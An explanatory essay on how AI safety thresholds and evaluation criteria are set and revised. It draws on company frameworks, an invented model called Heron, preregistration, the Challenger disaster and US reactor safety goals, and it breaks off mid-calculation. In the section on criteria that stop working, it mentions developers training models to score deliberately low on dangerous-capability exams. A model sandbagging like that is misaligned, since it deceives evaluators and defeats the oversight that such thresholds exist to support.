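# How safety thresholds and evaluation criteria for AI are set and revised

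## What safety thresholds are and when they can be fixed

A safety threshold is a line that triggers a duty or a refusal when a system crosses it. Engineers and regulators have used such lines for decades. For instance, an applicant for a US reactor licence must show that radiation doses after a severe accident would stay below stated figures. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models (the trained programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT) have written their own thresholds, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to attach legal duties to them.

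To decide whether an AI system has crossed a safety threshold, people need an evaluation criterion, meaning the test, the scoring rule and the pass mark. They may know a lot or a little about the system when they choose thresholds and criteria, and they often change them later.

### Risk, capability and compute

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a given chance of death per person per year. AI companies rarely state one in full. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies on their safety frameworks, the published documents that describe a company's thresholds, its evaluations and what happens when a threshold is crossed. All twelve scored below 25% on stating the maximum risk they would accept.

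Thresholds more often put a number on severity than on probability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's framework of August 2025 used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These definitions describe probability only in words, if at all. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and xAI's framework required a "foreseeable and non-trivial" one.

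Most company thresholds are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and trigger stated safeguards or a halt once met. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Other companies combine capability with expected harm. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which depends on what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's.

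A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and US Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, set a reporting duty at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, which nobody can do reliably for capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, depends on the legal compute thresholds, unlike its older Preparedness Framework.

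### An invented model, from threshold to safeguard

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU presumes from that amount of computation that Heron poses systemic risk, so the company has legal duties before anyone has tested the model.

Under the capability threshold in the company's own framework, Heron must not give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon unless strong safeguards are in place. Nobody can observe that capability directly, so the company writes an evaluation criterion, a set of 200 questions about laboratory faults with a pass mark of 60%, the average score of working virologists. If Heron had scored 20%, the company could reasonably have stopped testing. Heron's actual score of 72% is harder to interpret, because diagnosing a failed cell culture on paper is very different from growing one. Evaluators call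 this kind of exam a rule-out test, meaning that failing it is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it proves little. The company can now run a harder test, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without Heron, or it can treat the threshold as crossed.

It chooses the latter, and safeguards come due. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as a filter on outputs, limits on access, or protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). How strong should they be? With a risk threshold the company could calculate an answer. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract what would have happened without AI:

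added harm = (attempts × chance × harm, with AI) − (attempts × chance × harm, without AI)

Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without Heron, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If Heron without safeguards raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, so Heron adds 9.9. A company that tolerates one added death a year needs safeguards that remove about nine tenths of that increase. Anterola and colleagues also adjust the estimated harm for how the model is released. Vetting customers lowers the estimate, and publishing the weights can raise it because anyone could then remove the filters.

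All these inputs are made up, and the real ones are hardly better. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they found the evidence too limited to support a number. A company can still argue from capability to safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Heron's safety case would have to argue that the filters and monitoring work, since the company could hardly claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

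The result of the subtraction depends on the choice of baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from competitors' models. If a rival has already released something as capable as Heron, the baseline rises from 0.1 to 10 and Heron's marginal risk falls to roughly zero, although Heron has not changed. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI does take other developers' behaviour into account elsewhere in its framework. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies which measure themselves against competitors could lower their standards together.

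OpenAI went through the same steps in 2026 with its upcoming model Astra. Its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out that level. Someone at the company had to judge that the scores were high enough to say this. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

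### When people fix a criterion, and what they can change

Consider the point at which Heron's developer could have settled on its 200 questions and its 60% mark.

The company could set the threshold before designing Heron. Nobody would yet know how the model performs, so nobody could adjust the threshold to suit the result, but the company may well pick a poor test for a system that does not exist yet. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, partly takes this approach. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

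It could also write the test during Heron's assessment, after the threshold is set. Magic, a company that builds coding models, allowed for this in 2024 when it published capability levels that it called illustrative and promised detailed evaluations before deployment. US reactor regulators have a much longer record of settling criteria while reviewing an application.

The company could instead wait for the results. Suppose Heron answers 144 of the 200 questions correctly. The staff then discover that the answers to 70 of the questions were online, and that Heron got all 70 right. They drop those questions, and Heron's score on the remaining 130 is 57%, which is below the threshold. The correction may be sound, since a memorised answer shows little skill. But people facing a launch date can also look very hard for reasons to discount a score.

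Because AI models come in series, a test revised after one model's results may still be in place before the next model is designed. The 130-question test came after Heron's results but before the design of its successor, so the company could truthfully present the revision both as a lesson from Heron and as an advance commitment for the successor.

Dropping questions changes the test but not the threshold's wording. A company can also change the wording itself. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which in 2026 replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. People can also disagree about what the same wording means. After OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level for cyberattacks, safety experts claimed that the company was required to add safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only when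 high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not shown such autonomy (Fortune, 2026). The room for disagreement depends partly on how a threshold is drafted. A prescriptive rule, which specifies in detail what someone must build or do, leaves less room than a principle-level criterion, which states the required outcome or quality and leaves the means and much of the proof to the developer.

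Zhu counts a revision as a material change if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or the consequence. Microsoft made a material change when it went from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve. Many other edits, such as spelling corrections, are trivial.

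### Who writes the thresholds and who checks them

In US nuclear power, a single federal agency writes the criteria and judges applications against them. That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since. AI companies mostly draft their own thresholds, run their own tests and decide for themselves what the results mean. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often unclear who inside the company makes the final decision.

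Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Independent evaluators do similar work. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that also introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Other nonprofits, including SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, grade developers' frameworks.

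The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk management in the field as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn practices into law. Companies that sign the EU code must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In California, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state thus enforces a framework that the developer wrote, and according to Stelling and colleagues, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

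### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

Many of the frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a stated capability appears. Zhu credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, with framing the idea this way. It appeals to people who disagree about how near the danger is, because they only have to agree on what to do if it arrives. In the stricter version that Stelling and colleagues favour, both the capability and the safeguard are measurable. If Heron scores above 60%, its filter must block, say, 99% of dangerous requests in testing, and the company must pause if it can't achieve that. By METR's count in December 2025, nine of twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

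Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The practice spread after 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had chosen them. It also had to be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, a condition meant to benefit outsiders. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The text allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they give their reasons in public. The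 UK government reported that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary. Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. The dates below follow Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026.

| Company | Framework | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Feb 2025 | same |
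| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Sep 2023 | Jul 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Feb 2025 | same |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Feb 2025 | same |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Apr 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Jul 2024 | same |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Feb 2025 | Apr 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 |
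| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Jun 2024 | Jul 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Feb 2025 | same |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Dec 2023 | Apr 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Feb 2025 | Jun 2026 |

Seven of the twelve appeared in February 2025, the month of the French summit. OpenAI's entry may become outdated, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

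METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists signatories without a framework, including 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no public framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now Z.ai. It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have signed a Chinese set of commitments.

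### Improvement or relaxation

Seven of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks, and people disagree about what the revisions mean. One view is that thresholds should change as knowledge grows. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people that "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases" (RBC-Ukraine, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, 2026). The obvious worry is that competitive pressure will lead a company to overestimate its safety measures. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute spoke of a "moving goalpost" after four leading companies had, in the institute's account, weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

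When criteria change alongside the system, Stelling and colleagues think an outsider cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without change logs and stated reasons. In Heron's case, someone who saw only the new 130-question test could not tell which had happened. They would need to know when the company first saw the 72%, which questions it removed, and whether anybody had searched as hard for faults that lowered the score as for faults that raised it.

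## Why fix criteria in advance, and why revise them

An outsider who can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one might prefer that the criteria stay fixed once an assessment has begun. Economists and medical researchers have given good reasons for fixing them, and the space shuttle programme is a well-documented example of what can happen otherwise. The main argument for allowing revisions is that people know least about a technology when they first write rules for it.

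### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can get worse results by always making the best decision available at the time than by binding itself to a rule, because people act in advance on what they expect the government to do later. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but the planner will later want to abandon it.

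One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect any houses built there, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

Suppose that living on a floodplain is worth $30 million to the residents, levees cost $50 million, and a flood without levees would do $80 million of damage. People who expect no levees stay away, because they would risk $80 million to gain $30 million. But once the houses are there, the government does better to spend $50 million on levees than to let the residents lose $80 million. People foresee this and build houses, and society ends up $20 million worse off than if nobody had moved in, even though the decision to build levees was correct when the government made it.

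In the mathematical version, society's welfare S depends on people's decisions in two periods, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and on the government's policies, π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>. A government that waits until the second period chooses π<sub>2</sub> with x<sub>1</sub> already settled. It therefore leaves out the effect that the expected π<sub>2</sub> had on x<sub>1</sub>:

∂x<sub>1</sub>/∂π<sub>2</sub> × (∂S/∂x<sub>1</sub> + ∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub> × ∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)

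The part before the bracket is how much the expected policy changes people's early decisions, and the bracket is how much that change matters to society. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting.

Fixing a safety threshold before a model is built can give the developer more reason to design for it. Developers decide early how much to spend on safety, based partly on how strict they expect the assessment to be. If a regulator waits until a model is finished to decide how strictly to apply a threshold, a refusal would waste the money spent on training, so the regulator may give way. A developer who expects this has less reason to design for the strict version. The same can happen inside a company, where engineers may plan on the assumption that management will waive a limit.

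Kydland and Prescott recommended rules even for policymakers who are not "stupid or evil". They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and they wanted institutions to make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules on taxes and money that take effect only after two years. In AI, several generations of models can come out in two years, so a delay that long might leave a bad test in force for all of them.

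A rule fixed in advance can still allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action every time from rules that specify in advance how to respond to different situations. If-then commitments are the second kind.

### Choosing the test after the results

Fixing a criterion also prevents people from picking whichever test gives the answer they want. Suppose a company has five tests, and an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each of them, independently of the others. If the company names one test beforehand, an unsafe system gets through 20% of the time. If the company runs all five and then decides which one counts, an unsafe system gets through unless it fails every test:

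1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67

The chance of approval rises from 20% to about 67%, although none of the tests has become easier. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, and with five near-copies of the same test it would stay close to 20%.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the company chooses which test counts after seeing the results. Suppose that half of all systems are unsafe, and that on each of five independent tests a safe system passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the company names the test in advance, about 18% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If it instead counts any test the system passed, about 40% are.

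Running five tests is fine. If the company had promised beforehand that a system must pass all five, an unsafe one would get through about 3 times in 10,000. That rule would be hard on developers, because a safe system would fail at least one test 41% of the time. A hostile reviewer who could pick the worst result afterwards could reject the same 41% of safe systems, so developers also benefit from settling the criterion early.

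This can happen without anyone cheating, because staff who believe their model is safe may sincerely find the test it passed more relevant than the four it failed.

### Preregistration in medicine and economics

Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else, and researchers who have seen all the results can present the best one as the main finding. To prevent this, they can preregister the trial, which means publicly declaring the main outcome before they have results.

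Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were preregistered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. However, 12 of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have been close to the pre-2000 rate.

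Because this compares two periods, something else may also have changed. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, and found that about the same share used a placebo (60% before, 64% after). Industry support was very common in the later trials, but they would expect that to produce more positive results. Approvals of new heart drugs also fell from about 1998, so preregistration may not explain all of the drop in positive results.

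Evidence from economics is less encouraging. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result counts as statistically significant. Preregistered studies showed no less p-hacking overall, often because the registration was too vague to restrict what the researchers did later, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

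Many AI thresholds are closer to the vague registrations. A company that promises to act if its model gives novices "substantial help" still has to decide which questions to ask and what the pass mark is.

Researchers can also change a declared outcome later. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials whose main outcome was changed after registration were more likely to report a significant result. Some of those changes may have had good scientific reasons, but one would expect the same pattern if some investigators switched to whichever outcome gave a significant result.

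### Drift in the space shuttle programme

A standard can also weaken when people judge each new case against the last one they accepted, even if nobody picks a convenient test. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. After some flights, engineers found that gas had unexpectedly eroded the rings. A second ring held each time, and NASA waived the requirements for the rings instead of stopping to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed during launch, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

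In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept the damage. Engineers would find more erosion than they expected, study it and conclude that it was safe to fly. Often the next flight came back with less damage or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. When they found worse damage than any they had accepted before, it seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She stresses that the decisions made sense to the people involved, who followed the rules and halted flights for clearer dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct.

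Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review. The review was adversarial and open to all, but the senior reviewers relied on the project groups' engineering analysis and ended up ratifying what the groups had already accepted.

The final decision to launch Challenger followed the same pattern. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that recommendation while its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision knew about neither the written recommendation nor the engineers' continued objections. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA and the company the day before the launch.

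Small relaxations add up. Suppose a company tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year, then raises that limit by 25% on four occasions. It now tolerates about 2.4 times the original risk (1.25<sup>4</sup>). Someone who compares each version only with the one before it sees a 25% increase each time, but the increases over the original are 25%, 56%, 95% and 144%.

NASA had no such figures for the O-rings, and Vaughan's evidence comes from programmes that ended in disaster. Engineers elsewhere must often have accepted an unexpected result and been right, but those cases rarely get written about. Her account is therefore good evidence that a series of reasonable-looking decisions can end very badly, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. It also shows that fixing a criterion in advance is not always enough, since NASA had requirements for the O-rings and waived them.

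### The Collingridge dilemma

Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what the controls should be. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and control has become "costly and slow". David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews his analysis. If he was right, people who set criteria before a technology exists do so when they know least about its harms.

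The dilemma is milder in some fields than in others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found that regulators had often managed well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They did much worse when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, such as the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons, which were once thought harmless. Parson also expects trouble with loosely defined technologies whose effects depend on how people use them, and he includes AI among these. Early thresholds are therefore probably more reliable for familiar harms, such as an AI model helping someone make a known pathogen, than for harms that depend on how millions of people use the model.

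Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply and quickly. For an AI developer, this is a reason to start with a limited release that it can withdraw, because it can't take back model weights once it has published them.

If control gets harder as businesses come to depend on a technology, tightening a limit will usually be harder than relaxing one. The dilemma is sometimes used to argue for starting with loose limits and tightening them later, but that argument overlooks this difficulty. Parson describes a similar argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who held that when nobody knows how much fishing is safe, political pressure leads to more fishing. It seems better to start with a strict limit and loosen it as evidence comes in, although this would delay some useful products.

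### Criteria that stop working

A test that is sound when written can lose its value because people respond to it. Kydland and Prescott took a version of this point from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that changing a policy changes how people behave, so relationships measured under the old policy may no longer hold.

Heron's exam on laboratory faults was a sound rule-out test while nothing depended on the score. Once a high score triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to train its models to do badly on such questions. A model might then score 20% and still help a novice who asks differently. The exam also fails if every new model scores above 60%, because it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. The company then needs a harder test.

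The facts behind a requirement can change as well. Assuming ten serious attempts a year, Heron's developer needed safeguards that removed nine tenths of the added harm to stay near its limit of one added death a year. Suppose it then learns that there are 100 attempts a year. Without safeguards, Heron would add 99 deaths a year, and the same safeguards would leave 9.9. If the company keeps its safeguard requirement, it will tolerate about ten times the risk it said it would, so it has to revise the requirement to keep the risk threshold fixed.

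Sometimes the limit is wrong. Genus and Stirling recount how a single scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and how his findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Keeping such a limit for the sake of consistency continues to expose people to a harm that others could have measured. Collingridge used the case to warn about fields in which one expert has too much influence, so it also bears on who sets a limit.

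A fixed criterion can also lead people to ignore something true. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart trial published in 1975, patients lived no longer on the treatments during the planned follow-up. Kaplan and Irvin note that a later, unplanned follow-up did show a survival benefit from niacin, but they left it out of their count because the investigators had not specified it beforehand. A doctor would still want to know about it. The sensible response to such a finding is to run a new trial with survival on niacin as its declared outcome, and to wait for the result before calling the drug a success.

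### Who should do the revising

These are sound reasons to revise criteria, but they don't show that the party being assessed should revise them. Heron's developer may be right that 70 of the exam answers were online, but it is a poor judge of what should happen next because it wants to launch. A company that must act when a threshold is crossed also has a reason not to declare that it has been crossed.

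A developer can give outsiders its evidence and proposed correction and let them decide whether to revise the criterion. Their decision can then draw on the developer's knowledge, since developers can fairly say they know their models best. Developers can also fairly say that outsiders are slow, but they can keep the old criterion until the outsiders decide.

A safety body can be formally independent and still fail to provide effective oversight. NASA's internal safety organisation depended on NASA for its money and authority and could not run its own tests. An external panel was independent, but Vaughan found that it inspected only occasionally and heard about problems only if NASA's engineers had already called them serious. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency.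 NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still drew their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA had accepted damage from falling foam for years when it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Parson would give more power to technically competent public bodies, which could tighten or loosen controls as they learn. He admits this would move decisions away from elected politicians and raise questions about accountability. Such bodies could also make Kehoe's mistake if they relied on one dominant expert or on the developer's data.

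### When each approach does better

How long a test should stay fixed depends largely on how fast knowledge is growing. If nobody expects to learn much between writing a test and using it, fixing the test has little downside and prevents people from choosing a test to suit the results. In AI, a test may be out of date within a year, so a company that fixes one for longer will probably end up either ignoring it or following it when it no longer measures anything useful. The company can handle this by scheduling revisions in advance for the periods between models.

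The case for a fixed limit is stronger when an error would do serious harm, particularly if nobody could reverse it. A company can experiment with the rules for a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions, since users will complain and it can change the filter the next day. It should be much slower to relax the conditions for publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It has less reason to be slow in tightening a limit, because waiting two years to correct one known to be too loose could also do serious harm.

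Revising criteria is safer when the people doing it have no stake in the launch and can get evidence without asking the developer. When a developer revises its own criteria, as most AI companies do, there is more reason to fix them early and to change them slowly and publicly.

Finally, if the result is already known, the safest course is to apply the change only to the next model. But some faults, such as Heron's leaked answers, are too serious to leave in place. In that case, the company could keep the 60% pass mark, ask someone who has not seen Heron's results to write 70 new questions of the same difficulty, and promise before running the test to accept the new score.

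## How threshold values are derived

Keeping Heron's 60% pass mark is only worthwhile if 60% was a sensible figure to begin with. Heron's developer took it from the average score of working virologists. Regulators who need to set a limit on deaths have few such obvious reference points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries decide how much risk is acceptable. Some infer an acceptable level from the risks people already take. A few systematically weigh costs against benefits, but most appear to have copied a figure from another industry or country.

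### Starr's comparison with everyday risks

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, pioneered the comparison with risks people already take. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he used accident statistics to estimate how much danger society accepts in return for the benefits of a technology. He assumed that trade-offs people had long lived with showed roughly what they would accept. He also separated risks people choose, such as skiing, from risks others impose on them, such as a nearby power station.

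By 1981 Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, and had risk figures for nuclear power. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains his reasoning. He put the upper limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, about the same as the risks of routine living. His target for designers was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The wide gap between the two left room for errors in the estimates.

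In a town of 100,000 people, the upper limit would allow ten deaths a year and the design target one death in a thousand years. Both figures come from comparisons with everyday risks, so they depend heavily on which risks one picks. People may tolerate a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, in which case the statistics are weak evidence of what they would agree to. Risks also add up, so a society that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk from each of ten technologies has accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk overall.

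Copying has led regulators to agree on some figures but not others. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the frequency regulators consider acceptable ranges from 1 in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

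Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup>, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. The limit allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years.

### The 1986 safety goals for US reactors

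A 1954 US law required reactors to provide "adequate protection" without defining the term. Regulators licensed reactors for many years without quantifying it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical goals, and it drafted a trial set the next year. The NRC held two workshops, published a proposal for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

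The NRC first stated its goals in words. People near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. To quantify these goals, the NRC compared reactors with other causes of death, as Starr had. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people face from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.

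Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The limits are therefore:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in 1 million a year

Among 100,000 people living near a plant, about 200 would die of cancer in an ordinary year. The goal allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

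The NRC explained that it chose 0.1% because people living or working nearby would have no special concern about a risk that small. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have made both limits ten times looser. The choice depended on how much extra risk the neighbours should have to bear, which no calculation could have settled.

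The measured risk also depends on which neighbours are counted. For prompt deaths, the NRC averaged the risk over people within one mile of the site boundary. For cancer, it first proposed 50 miles and later changed this to 10, because most of the significant exposure would be within 10 miles. If all the exposure were within 10 miles and people lived evenly spread out, averaging over 50 miles would make the same plant look 25 times safer, because the larger circle has 25 times the area.

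#### The limit on core damage

A reactor core can melt without killing anyone, since the containment building may hold the radioactive material and people may leave in time. The number of deaths is much harder to estimate than the frequency of core melts, so in 1982 the NRC also proposed a subsidiary limit on melts. A large-scale core melt should normally happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one melt per century.

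Dividing the limit on prompt deaths by the limit on core melts shows how they fit together:

(5 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 200

A plant exactly at the core-melt limit meets the goal for prompt deaths only if a melt would give the average person within a mile of it less than a 1 in 200 chance of prompt death. The containment and the evacuation plan have to keep the chance that low.

The NRC kept the core-melt limit in the 1983 trial but left it out of the 1986 statement. It proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for the core-melt limit again, along with a requirement that at most one melt in ten should lead to a large release. With the core-melt limit at 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, this would allow a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times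 as often as the NRC had proposed. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that subsidiary limits could be useful in regulatory decisions, but saw no need to add them to the policy statement. Many countries now use a limit on core damage as a safety goal.

The result also depends on how analysts combine uncertain estimates. The NRC chose the mean. If three equally credible estimates put the frequency of a core melt at 1, 2 and 30 in 100,000 reactor-years, the middle estimate is below the limit of 10 in 100,000, but the mean is 11, so the plant does not meet the limit.

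The NRC points out that the goals were a policy statement, not a regulation. To get a licence, applicants still had to satisfy the detailed design criteria, and meeting the goals was not enough. The goals did influence later decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants.

### From a threat to a capability threshold

AI developers have no long record of accidents to draw on, but they can start from a threat scenario, which describes how someone could use a model to cause serious harm. They ask which steps a model could make easier and how much help would make the risk too high. That amount of help becomes the capability threshold, and they then look for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

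Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company can use a risk threshold. It can use the threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a particular model and comparing the estimate with the threshold before deciding whether to release the model. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out which capability would push the risk over the threshold and then testing its models for that capability. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals indirectly, to judge which requirements to impose on plants.

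"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. A company could also use risk thresholds directly, but only as one consideration among several. For instance, a company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or run more tests.

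They also criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, since few people may want to carry out an attack or have access to the model.

#### A hypothetical calculation

This example uses invented figures to apply the subtraction from Heron's case to numbers of attacks. Each year, 1,000 people would like to carry out a biological attack. Without an AI model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A new model without safeguards would raise that chance to 1 in 10,000.

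without the model: 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 attacks a year

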